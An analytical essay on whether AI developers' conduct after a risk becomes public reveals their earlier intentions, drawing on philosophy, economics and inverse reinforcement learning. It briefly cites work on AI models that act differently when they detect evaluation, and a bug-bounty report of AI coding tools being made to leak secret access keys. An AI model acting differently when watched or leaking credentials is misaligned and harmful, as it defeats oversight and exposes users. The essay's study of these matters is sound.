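# Inferring what AI developers intended before a risk was public from what they did afterwards

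## The inference and the assumptions it needs

Companies often release products before anyone understands all the risks. When a risk later becomes public and the company carries on as before, critics tend to infer that it would have released the product even if it had known, or that it never cared about the harm. Critics have made this argument against many kinds of companies, including developers of artificial intelligence (AI). The argument is sometimes sound, but it depends on assumptions that critics seldom state.

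An invented case illustrates the assumptions. Orrin, a small company, releases a chatbot that reminds patients to take their medicines and answers questions about doses. Nobody inside or outside the company knows that in long conversations the chatbot sometimes agrees with a wrong dose suggested by the patient. A year later a university team publishes the finding and newspapers report it. Orrin issues no fix, adds no warning and keeps signing up clinics.

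Orrin's decision to release is its *earlier choice*, a term that also covers what it would have decided had it known of the risk. What it does after the finding appears is its *later conduct*. Here the later conduct is *persistence*, a failure to change course after a risk has become public. The critic reasons from the persistence to the earlier choice:

1. Orrin released the chatbot without a safeguard against wrong doses.
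2. A year later Orrin learned of the risk, as everyone else did.
3. Orrin then left the chatbot as it was.
4. A company that knows of a risk and leaves its product unchanged gives the risk little weight compared with the cost of a change.
5. Apart from the knowledge itself, nothing that bears on the decision differed between the release and the following year.
6. Therefore, had Orrin known of the risk at the release, it would have released the chatbot anyway.

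Premises 1 to 3 are matters of record, so the argument depends on premises 4 and 5. Premise 4 applies revealed preference, the method of inferring what an agent wants from what it chooses. Premise 5 extends that inference back a year.

### What Orrin intended, would have done and will do

The conclusion in line 6 is about what would have happened. Critics often move from there to claims about what Orrin actually intended, or what it will do next, but those claims need different evidence.

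What people at Orrin intended depends on what they had in mind at the time of the release. Nobody knew then about the wrong doses, so nobody can have meant to expose patients to them, and later conduct cannot change that. The philosopher French (1984), in *The Principle of Responsive Adjustment in Corporate Moral Responsibility*, defended this point with a graver case. In November 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing all 257 people aboard. A Royal Commission found that airline staff had moved a waypoint in the computerised flight path by 27 miles without telling the crew, and it traced the mistake to an operations division that put almost nothing in writing. According to French, the airline kept defending its procedures after the Commission reported. He held the airline morally responsible for the crash because of this, but denied that such conduct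 is strong evidence that anyone intended the earlier event.

A narrower claim about intention can still be justified. Orrin may have decided to skip tests of long conversations because they would delay the release. That decision would have been deliberate regardless of which problems the tests would have found. But the evidence for it would be test plans and emails from the time, rather than Orrin's later actions.

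A claim about what Orrin would have done had it known is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened if some fact had been different. Its truth depends on which other facts stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) includes W. V. Quine's example of Julius Caesar in command during the Korean War. It seems right to say that he would have used the atom bomb if the conversation is about his brutality, but that he would have used catapults if it is about his choice of weapons. Adding a detail to the "if" can also reverse the answer. A match that would have lit if struck would not have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. "If Orrin had known" doesn't specify whether the clinics, the regulators and the press also knew. A company that would release a product with a fault only it knew about might well hold back if its customers had already read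 about the fault.

The counterfactual usually rests on a claim about character, such as the claim that Orrin is the sort of company that puts sales before patients. Philosophers call a standing tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions a *disposition*. The obvious test for a disposition is to see what happens under those conditions, but philosophers have described many cases in which this test misleads. Several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) fit companies rather well. A fragile glass in packing material does not break when struck. Similarly, a company that wants to fix its product may be unable to because it has signed a contract that forbids changes. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if the sound brought in someone who hates styrofoam and tears it apart. Similarly, a company indifferent to a risk may withdraw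 its product once a regulator steps in.

The test can even create the disposition it seems to detect. As Lewis (1997) observed in *Finkish Dispositions*, a stimulus may itself cause a thing to gain the disposition it then displays. Public accusation could have this effect on Orrin. Orrin might have fixed the fault if a clinician had raised it privately, but refused once it faced the threat of lawsuits and its lawyers advised against any change that looked like an admission.

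Persistence is a better guide to what Orrin will do next. If Orrin ignored this finding in public view and its situation stays the same, it will probably ignore a similar one, whether the cause is indifference, disbelief or a contract. Forecasts get harder as conditions become less like those anyone has observed. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of the AI developer Anthropic lists past conduct by the company's leadership that the critic considers deceptive, and calls it "very unclear what they would do when it matters most". Forecasting what a developer would do in those conditions requires the same knowledge of motives as the counterfactual.

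### Who knew of the risk

In Orrin's story, nobody knew of the risk at first, and then everybody did. The story leaves out a state that matters a great deal to the argument, *private knowledge*, in which people inside the organisation know of a risk and outsiders do not. *Publicity* means that outsiders who can penalise the organisation have learned of the risk.

| Who knows of the risk | The developer's information | Outside pressure on the developer |
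|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | None |
| Only the developer (private knowledge) | Knows the risk | None yet, though it may fear discovery |
| Everyone (publicity) | Knows the risk | Customers, courts, regulators and the press can impose costs |

Both the developer's information and the pressure on the developer change between the top row and the bottom row. Critics who say that Orrin would have gone ahead "had it known" usually mean the middle row, but their evidence comes from the bottom row.

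Evidence from American mining suggests that pressure can change companies' behavior even when they learn little new. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports, although a government website already carried the same records. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners do not report to the SEC. According to a summary of the research, Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the requirement cut safety citations by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity fell by 0.9 percent. The owners can hardly have learned much about their own mines by copying out existing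 records, but they now had to show those records to investors. Mutual funds' holdings in a company fell more than twice as much when it reported a particularly serious breach to the SEC as when the breach appeared on the government website alone. Some executives may have read the records more closely once investors would see them, so the study comes close to separating the effect of pressure from that of information but does not do so perfectly. An observer who saw only the fall in injuries might have concluded that owners had just discovered a danger that they had in fact known about for years.

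If a company persists despite growing pressure towards safety, it would also have gone ahead without that pressure, as long as nothing else has made changing course harder. Usually *lock-in* has grown as well: the investment, customers and contracts built up since the earlier choice, which make changing course harder. At the release, Orrin could have delayed for a month and lost a month's sales. A year later, clinics have arranged their work around the chatbot, and withdrawing it would mean breaking contracts. The inference therefore requires the added pressure to outweigh the added difficulty of changing course, and outsiders can rarely measure either.

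The pressure that publicity puts on a company also varies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the SEC. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as damage to democratic processes. The paper attributes this gap to the lack of a single victim who can hold the company to account when a harm is spread over everyone. If so, a company can persist after such a harm becomes public and face few consequences. Its situation is then close to one in which only it knew of the risk, so its persistence is better evidence of what it would have done in that case. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, so the public record seldom shows directly whether a company knew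 before the public did.

### The five assumptions

Premises 4 and 5 hold only if all of the following are true.

1. The developer believed the warning. Orrin's engineers may have rerun the test, failed to reproduce the wrong doses and concluded that the university team had made a mistake.
2. It was able to change. Orrin may license the underlying language model from another company and have no means of altering it.
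3. Its aims stayed the same. A company that set out to help patients may care mainly about growth after a year of taking investors' money.
4. Its incentives stayed the same. Lawsuits, press coverage and lock-in all alter what Orrin would gain or lose from a fix.
5. The same people decided. The founder who approved the release may have sold the company before the finding appeared.

It is hard for outsiders to check what people believe, as the Erebus case shows. Air New Zealand kept insisting that pilot error had caused the crash. Its executives may have believed this, but they also had a reason to say it even if they didn't, because the airline faced settlements with the victims' relatives. In either case, the airline would have made the same public statements and left its procedures unchanged.

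The assumption about people has a deeper problem, because a company has no single mind. Bant points out in *Catching the Corporate Conscience* that the law generally demands proof of a corporation's mental state, as it does for a human defendant. English law has traditionally relied on identification theory, which looks at the mental state of a senior person. If Orrin's founder left during the year, that would mean looking at the founder's mental state at the release and the successor's after the finding, and the successor's persistence is weak evidence about the founder.

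A failed assumption does not clear the company. Suppose new managers took over at Orrin who cared more about patients than the founder had, but they still could not alter the licensed model. The founder may have been as indifferent as the critic believes, even though the persistence does not show it. How far persistence should shift an observer's view in such a case depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable persistence is under one explanation than under another.

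### Why the answer matters

Some kinds of blame do not require the inference. Under French's principle of responsive adjustment, a party can be to blame for a harm it did not intend if it later refuses, without a good excuse, to change the behaviour that caused the harm. In one of French's examples, a man gets drunk, drives onto someone's property and damages it, and later goes back to the pub to get drunk again. Going back makes the first episode part of his character, when it might otherwise have passed for an accident. The legal scholar Brent Fisse developed a related idea, reactive fault. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022) describes it as fault for failing to react responsibly to crime that has come to light within an organisation. Someone who reasons this way can fault Orrin for its silence without knowing what it wanted at the release.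 Inability to change would still count in Orrin's defence, since French accepts continuing incapacity as an excuse.

Critics who blame Orrin for what it *would* have done have more to prove. Philosophers have argued over such blame under the heading of moral luck, the question of whether factors outside a person's control can affect how that person deserves to be judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes Norvin Richards's view that people deserve judgment for what they would have done, and that what they actually do is often the strongest evidence of it. Michael Zimmerman goes further, holding two assassins equally culpable when one shoots his target and the other would have done so had a truck not blocked his view.

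Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, disagrees. Hanna imagines Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids the road. It seems wrong to call him as culpable as a man who broke the promise. A company can behave like Jimmy, for instance by giving an outside board the power to stop a release because its managers distrust their own judgment near a sales deadline. Some philosophers also doubt that there is any truth about what a free agent would have done. If they are right, line 6 of the critic's argument may be neither true nor false.

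Prediction matters most to people who have to decide what to do about Orrin. A regulator who thinks the company is indifferent will turn to penalties. But if Orrin cannot change the model it licenses, penalties alone will not fix the chatbot, and the regulator would do better to approach the model's supplier.

The case for publishing a risk depends on the same facts. If Orrin would have acted on private knowledge, the university team could have secured a fix with an email. If Orrin responds only to pressure, publication gets the fix made, much as the financial reports did in mining. If Orrin persists regardless, publication can still warn patients not to rely on the chatbot and prompt rival developers to test their own products for the same fault.

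Evidence on when the inference holds comes from theories of choice and belief, court rulings, controlled experiments and studies of companies before and after disclosure. Corporate archives sometimes show directly what managers knew and wanted. The most heated arguments now are about the record of AI developers up to late 2026.

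## What choices can and cannot reveal about aims

Revealed preference, the method behind the critic's fourth premise, comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed describing consumers purely by what they buy, because nobody could measure the satisfaction, or utility, that earlier theories assumed they pursued. Suppose a shopper can afford either a basket of apples or a basket of pears, and takes the apples. A consistent shopper will not take the same pears on another day when the apples are still affordable. Each choice at other prices and incomes rules out more of what the shopper might do next. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how economists now fit a utility function to the choices they have observed, then use it to predict choices in situations they have not observed. A critic who reasons from Orrin's persistence to its release takes the same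 step.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, calls Samuelson's idea of inferring preferences from choices "more a thought experiment than a practical proposal", because researchers rarely see one person choose under many different prices. A critic of an AI developer often has only one decision to work from, made under one set of conditions.

### Wants and beliefs

In classical theory, people's choices follow from their preferences. Samuelson's revealed preference theory reversed this order, so that choice comes first and a preference is only a formal summary of it, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. Sen was an early critic of the approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), Hausman argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. He thought its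 defenders had mistaken the legitimate concern that economics should be testable for a ban on referring to anything subjective.

Much of the criticism concerns belief. Beck repeats the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be bad at predicting what Sam eats next. Thoma defends a version of the theory that describes options as the chooser sees them, so that Sam chose what Sam took to be avocado cream. But this description includes Sam's beliefs, which an observer still has to find out.

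Manski uses the ultimatum game, a standard experiment, to show that people with different aims can make the same choice if their beliefs differ. A proposer offers a responder a share of, say, $100. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two aims (maximising one's own payoff, or caring equally about both players' payoffs) with three beliefs about which offers responders will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. One of the four cares only about their own payoff but thinks a $25 offer has a 25 percent chance of acceptance, a $50 offer a 50 percent chance, and so on. By this proposer's estimates, offering $25 earns $18.75 on average and offering $50 earns $25, the most any offer can bring.

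A wrong assumption about people's beliefs can also make them look indifferent. Manski found this in a model of how young people choose whether to stay in education. If they ignore their own ability when they estimate what schooling will earn them, a researcher who assumes they account for it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the returns. A critic could make the same mistake by assuming that Orrin's engineers found the university study as convincing as the critic did.

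### A worked example

Suppose a developer gains *g* by continuing rather than stopping. It estimates that its product has a chance *p* of causing a serious harm, and it gives that harm a weight *w*, in the same units as *g*. The developer continues if *g* is greater than *p* × *w*.

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical developers. Alder cares a great deal about the harm but doubts it will happen. Birch thinks it is as likely as not to happen but cares little about it.

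| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of harm (*p*) | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Weight given to the harm (*w*) | 500 | 10 |
| *p* × *w* | 5 | 5 |
| Now, with a gain of 10 | Continues | Continues |
| Before the product grew, with a gain of 3 | Stops | Stops |
| Now, after proof that the chance is 0.5 | Stops (*p* × *w* is 250) | Continues (*p* × *w* is 5) |

Alder gives the harm fifty times as much weight as Birch does, but both continue when the gain is 10. Their decisions show only that, for each developer, the estimated probability of harm times its weight (*p* × *w*) is below 10. A critic who also knew that Birch's estimate of the probability was 0.5 could conclude that Birch gives the harm a weight below 20.

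The critic's inference about the past is wrong for both companies. Before the product grew, continuing was worth only 3, and either company would have stopped if it had known of the risk and estimated it as it does now. Each continues today because it has more to lose by stopping.

The inference succeeds with different numbers. Suppose a third developer's product has also grown, so continuing is worth 10, but the developer would now lose customers worth 8 to bad publicity if it continued. If it continues anyway, for a net gain of 2, *p* × *w* must be below 2, so it would also have continued when the gain was 3. In general, a developer that continues now would also have continued earlier if its net gain from continuing was at least as large then, and if *p* and *w* would have been the same. The critic can infer this without knowing whether the developer doubted the risk or didn't care about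 it.

All of this assumes that the critic can estimate the gain. Zambrano's *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* shows that when an observer knows neither an agent's payoffs nor its beliefs, any sequence of actions could have come from an agent who maximises utility.

### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to teach machines by example. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, estimates the reward from observed behaviour. It can work well in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes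 by 16 to 24 percent.

The difficulty is that many rewards produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent in situation *s* takes action *a* and receives reward *r*(*s*, *a*). Choose any function *h* that gives each situation a number, and replace the reward with

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* × (expected *h* of the next situation) − *h*(*s*),

where *β* is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. The agent now gets a bonus for where it is likely to arrive and pays a charge for where it starts. Over a whole course of action the bonuses and charges cancel, apart from the first charge, which no choice can affect. The agent therefore behaves exactly as before. But the formula uses the old odds of getting from one situation to another. If those odds change, the terms stop cancelling, and an agent with reward *r*′ may act differently from an agent with reward *r*. Rawat and Rust stress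 this point because economists usually infer preferences in order to predict what people will do after such a change.

They also recount an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged robot. One method inferred a reward that depended on how the robot's original body moved, and the robot failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. With a method designed to separate the aim from the circumstances, the robot found a new way to crawl. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that when an analyst leaves something out of the model, the inferred reward can end up including the agent's beliefs and constraints. If Orrin had a contract that forbade changes and the critic didn't know about it, obeying the contract would look like a lack of concern for patients.

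Prediction can fail even when the observer knows the agent's aim. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses treatments and has learned their effects correctly. It would behave identically under either of two internal models of how treatment, disease and blood pressure interact. But if doctors then use it for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed, the two models lead to opposite treatments. The paper proves that if the system has information that something has changed, but not how, its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision. It also proves that behaviour alone can never establish that such a system "intends" to be unfair to a group, on a common definition of fairness. A critic who uses a company's conduct during a public controversy to infer what it intended at an earlier, quiet product launch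 has a similar problem, because publicity changes the company's customers, legal exposure and competition at once.

These results still assume an agent that pursues its aims competently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward.

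When many explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this preference does not help in inferring what an agent wants from what it does. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express an explanation, and several absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. The agent might want nothing and follow a fixed rule, want precisely to do each thing it does, or want the opposite and get everything wrong. Reversing both the wants and the planning in a sensible explanation also produces another of about the same length that fits equally well. The proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones.

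Orrin may have been efficient but indifferent to patients, or it may have cared about them but been so disorganised that the university's report sat unread in a support queue. Watching the company in more situations may not settle which is true, because an observer can always attribute the new behaviour to new mistakes. People still judge each other's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", prior views about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour.

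### What restores an answer

A theory of someone's mistakes can be enough to infer their aims from their choices. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a person who has just seen a coin land heads six times. He chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, he chooses the reverse. If he believes the gambler's fallacy, that a run of heads makes tails more likely, he must prefer blueberries, because he always attaches them to the result he expects. If he instead enjoys betting on a change, his choices don't show which berry he prefers. An observer could interpret a company's choices in the same way, with help from a well-documented error such as escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course because of what they have already spent.

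Researchers who know either what people want or what they believe can also infer the other from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed, reasonably, that servers want to win the game, and could then infer what the players believed about where to aim. To infer what people want, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true odds and that the value of one option in each situation is known. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, researchers set the value of stopping at zero. If the assumed value is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but make false predictions about new situations.

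If an agent is reasonably competent, seeing how it acts in different circumstances can help reveal its aims. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, from its behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. A critic of a developer could look for similar variation. If the developer left a fault in place when a fix would have cost it 10, but fixed a comparable fault when that would have cost it 4, then *p* × *w* probably lies between 4 and 10. If so, the developer would also have made the fix at a cost of 3, although this doesn't show why. Rawat and Rust also report work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that some counterfactual questions have definite answers even when the agent's underlying preferences can't be determined.

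Manski's remedy is to ask people to state their expectations as probabilities. For a company, the equivalent would be a written estimate of the risk, ideally made before anyone had a reason to defend the product. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) uses answers to hypothetical questions to account for hidden differences between people. The method can work even if the answers are biased, provided that different types of people answer differently and nobody changes type between the survey and the real decision. A developer's promises about future risks are also answers to hypothetical questions, so they are less useful if its leaders or priorities have since changed.

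Recent work recovers more from choices alone, but it needs a detailed model of the decision. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who decide how much costly information to gather before they choose. It shows that, in a benchmark case where people do not differ in hidden ways, an analyst can recover part of their preferences without knowing their beliefs. If the analyst can identify the rest of their preferences, the analyst can also recover their beliefs, even mistaken ones. Without knowing the beliefs, however, the analyst may learn only some features of the remaining preferences.

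*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which inaccurate models of behaviour led to large errors about what people wanted. It also cites a finding by Freedman and colleagues that a mistake about which options someone had can lead to catastrophic errors in inferring their aims. Critics risk that mistake when they assume a developer could have changed its product.

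### Dispositions that publicity alters

Most methods for inferring aims also assume that observation does not change behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this assumption fails for AI models that can tell when someone is evaluating them. It fails for companies in the news as well, because they know that reporters and regulators are watching.

The philosopher C. B. Martin described an extreme version of the problem in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994). His "electro-fink" is a device that senses when a conductor touches a dead wire and instantly makes the wire live. Anyone who tests the wire will find a current, although the wire was dead until the test. A reverse electro-fink makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it.

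Publicity can likewise remove a company's willingness to fix a fault, as when Orrin's lawyers advise against anything that looks like an admission. It can also make an indifferent company willing, as when its managers meet injured customers and start to care. A prompt fix is then weak evidence of what the company would have done earlier.

A company can also act differently once a risk is public even though its inclinations have not changed. Beck discusses a person who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings. Someone who saw only the ordinary days would conclude that this person simply prefers coffee. Likewise, a company may always have been inclined to ignore private warnings and act on public ones. From outside, it looks the same as a company that publicity has reformed, but only the reformed company is likely to act on the next private warning.

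David Lewis's solution to Martin's puzzle helps state the critic's question properly. Roughly, Lewis looked at the internal properties a thing has before the test and asked how it would respond if it kept them. The wire in the reversed case is live because of its state before anyone touches it, even though the device would change that state. For Orrin, the relevant properties are the priorities, people and procedures it had at the release. The critic's question is then whether Orrin would have released the chatbot if those people had learned of the wrong doses and everything else about the company had stayed the same. Orrin's later conduct helps answer that question only to the extent that those properties survived the publicity.

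### What an organisation can intend

An organisation's intention could be what most of its members want, or what its most senior person wants. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a third possibility in *Group Agency* (2011), that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms views about the world, has goals and acts on both. Its views and goals depend on its members, but its procedures determine how their opinions combine, so the result can differ from what most of them think.

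Suppose three managers at Orrin vote on whether to fix the chatbot. Each would support a fix if the risk were real and the fix would work.

| | Is the risk real? | Would the fix work? | Vote on the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | For |
| Ben | Yes | No | Against |
| Carla | No | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Against |

Orrin's managers vote two to one to leave the chatbot alone. Yet most of them believe the risk is real, most believe the fix would work, and all of them care about patients. A critic who treated Orrin as one person would see someone who accepts the danger, has a remedy and refuses to use it. If the managers had voted separately on whether the risk was real and whether the fix would work, and acted on the results, Orrin would have made the fix.

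The example also shows that a change in conduct may reveal little. If Carla leaves and her replacement thinks the risk is real, the vote changes and Orrin fixes the chatbot, even though nobody's values have changed and nobody who stayed has learned anything.

A successor's conduct is weak evidence of a founder's personal decision, but an organisation's priorities can outlast its leaders. If the release resulted from a rule that no safety fix may delay a sale, and from bonuses tied to sales, a new chief executive who keeps both has kept the old priorities. The critic would then need to show that the same rule and bonuses were in force at the release and that they also explain the later refusal to act. Published criticism can lead to a change of leaders, and the successors may keep the product for reasons the founder never considered.

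## How much a failure to change should move a belief

A critic who cannot prove what Orrin would have done can still ask how much its persistence should shift the odds. A developer is *indifferent* if it would have released its product even knowing the risk, and *cautious* if it would have held back. Suppose an observer at first considers the two equally likely.

Forsyth (2004), in *Inferences about Actions Performed in Constraining Contexts*, used Bayes' theorem to describe how people judge someone's attitude from something the person did under constraint. The same rule works for developers:

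odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The ratio here is the probability of the evidence if the developer is indifferent, divided by its probability if the developer is cautious. If the situation would make both kinds of developer act alike, the ratio is 1 and the observer should not change their mind.

### Three worked cases

Suppose publicity puts a developer under strong pressure to change its product and nothing prevents it from doing so. An indifferent developer leaves its product unchanged with probability 0.4 and a cautious one with probability 0.1, so a failure to change is four times as likely if the developer is indifferent. An observer who started at 50% confidence that the developer is indifferent should move to 80%, while one who started at 20% should move to only 50%.

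Now suppose the developer does change course under the same pressure. A cautious developer would do so with probability 0.9, but an indifferent one would with probability 0.6, because bad publicity costs it money. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5 in favour of caution, which raises the observer's belief that the developer was cautious from 50% to 60%.

When pressure to change is weak and lock-in is heavy, almost all developers persist. If the probability of persisting is 0.95 for an indifferent developer and 0.7 for a cautious one, persistence raises the probability that a developer was indifferent from 50% to about 58%.

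| What the observer sees | Probability if indifferent | Probability if cautious | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence under strong pressure, with freedom to change | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% indifferent |
| Change under strong pressure, with freedom to change | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% cautious |
| Persistence under weak pressure, with heavy lock-in | 0.95 | 0.7 | 58% indifferent |

These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real developer. Under strong pressure, persistence shifts the observer's belief by 30 percentage points and change shifts it by only 10, because the observer already expected a change with probability 0.75. Lock-in reverses this asymmetry. When pressure is weak and lock-in is heavy, a cautious developer changes course with probability 0.3 and an indifferent one with probability 0.05, so a change should make the observer about 86% confident that the developer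 is cautious.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, give a model that explains why. A museum has a donation jar, and sometimes a stern attendant watches it. If *a* is the probability that a visitor donates, then

log(*a* / (1 − *a*)) = *s* + *d*,

where *s* is the push from the situation and *d* is the visitor's own disposition. With nobody watching, *s* is 0. A fairly generous visitor with *d* = 1 donates 73% of the time, and a less generous one with *d* = −1 donates 27% of the time. In their example the attendant adds 1.5 to *s*, which raises the generous visitor's rate to 92%. By the same formula, the other visitor's rate rises to 62%. A donation favours generosity by 2.7 to 1 when nobody is watching, but by only 1.5 to 1 in front of the attendant. Walking past the jar while the attendant watches favours the less generous disposition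 by about 5 to 1.

Adding 3 to *s* for both developers in the high-pressure case raises the probabilities from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.93 and 0.69, close to those in the lock-in case. So the same two developers can produce strong evidence in one situation and weak evidence in another, even though their dispositions haven't changed.

A developer's failure to change is usually still some evidence of what it intended, even when its situation made change difficult, because few situations make everyone act the same way. Walker and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 70 percent of students complied when told to write in favour of a controversial school policy. Critics of an AI developer therefore need to show only that a cautious developer in the same position would have been noticeably more likely to change, not that the developer was completely free to.

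### What makes persistence more or less telling

Lock-in makes both cautious and indifferent developers more likely to persist, but it can affect the cautious one more, because the indifferent one would probably have persisted anyway. Lock-in seldom rules out every response. Even if contracts keep Orrin from withdrawing its chatbot, it can still email its clinics about the wrong doses. The easier a step is, the more strongly a failure to take it suggests indifference.

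Legal advice complicates this, because lawyers may object most to the easy step. A warning to clinics is easy to send, but a patient's lawyer could present it as an admission, so even a cautious Orrin may stay silent.

A developer may also doubt the warning. Suppose that, under strong pressure, either kind of developer has an even chance of doubting it, and that doubters persist with probability 0.9. The overall probability of persistence becomes 0.65 for an indifferent developer and 0.5 for a cautious one, so persistence raises the probability that a developer is indifferent to only 57%, compared with 80% without doubt. *Will there be warning shots?*, published by If Anyone Builds It to accompany a book on the dangers of AI, argues that warnings about AI are unlikely to be clear, because many come from contrived laboratory tests and people can argue about what they mean. It also points out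 that developers have reason to play them down. If indifferent developers are quicker to find grounds for doubt, doubt is some evidence of indifference.

Outsiders may also mistake a quiet response for none. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the security researcher Aonan Guan reported to each company a way to make its AI coding tools leak secret access keys. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, but later paid Guan $500. Anthropic paid $100 and added to its security documentation, and Google paid an undisclosed sum. None of them published an advisory, so someone following their public notices would have seen no response. The lack of advisories also left people on older versions of the tools unaware that they were exposed.

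Quiet fixes are common in ordinary software. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traced 832 publicly catalogued flaws in open-source Java libraries. In 43 percent of cases, the maintainers' fix carried no public information connecting it to a vulnerability. Disclosure guidelines recommend this because a labelled fix can alert attackers before users have installed it.

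Some fixes are slow. For 18 percent of the flaws that Hasan and colleagues could date fully, the fixed version came out only after the US government's vulnerability database had listed the flaw. Users typically waited around eight or nine weeks for fixes to high-severity flaws in this group, and the most serious flaws did not get faster fixes. An observer who checked after a month would have recorded a failure to change by maintainers who were already working on a fix.

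The study also shows how a change can mislead. Hasan and colleagues followed 1,677 cases in which a project that relied on a faulty library moved to the fixed version. In 85 percent of them, the project moved after the flaw was publicly listed, but most projects were doing routine maintenance rather than responding to the news. Among a sample of the updates that had a linked discussion or change request, only 7 percent mentioned the flaw. Projects with a tool that automated routine version updates took a median of 10 days to adopt a fix after its release, compared with 111 days for those without one. Better-run projects may be more likely to use the tool, but an observer who inferred that the faster projects were more worried about the flaw would usually have been wrong.

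### Competition

A rival raises the cost of stopping, because customers and investors can go elsewhere. This raises *g* in the Alder and Birch example. A rival can also make stopping less useful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each AI lab gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In an illustrative version, three racing labs get through a period of very rapid progress in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much they devote to research would stretch it to 69 months. If only one lab slows down, the race does not slow, because the others gain as much from speed as before. A lab that cares about the danger may therefore decide that stopping would cost it a great deal and protect hardly anyone.

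*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how little an observer may learn about firms' motives from whether they race or hold back. In its model, two firms that care only about their profits choose how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research progresses at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when the risk is low and hold back to protect their profits when it is high. In between, either behavior can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

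So a purely selfish firm may slow down or race without any difference in its aims. Fudenberg and Koh add that concern for the rest of society would make restraint easier to sustain, so racing still counts somewhat against a firm. Delay can also have a selfish motive. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may put off releasing a product to learn from their rivals' experience with similar products.

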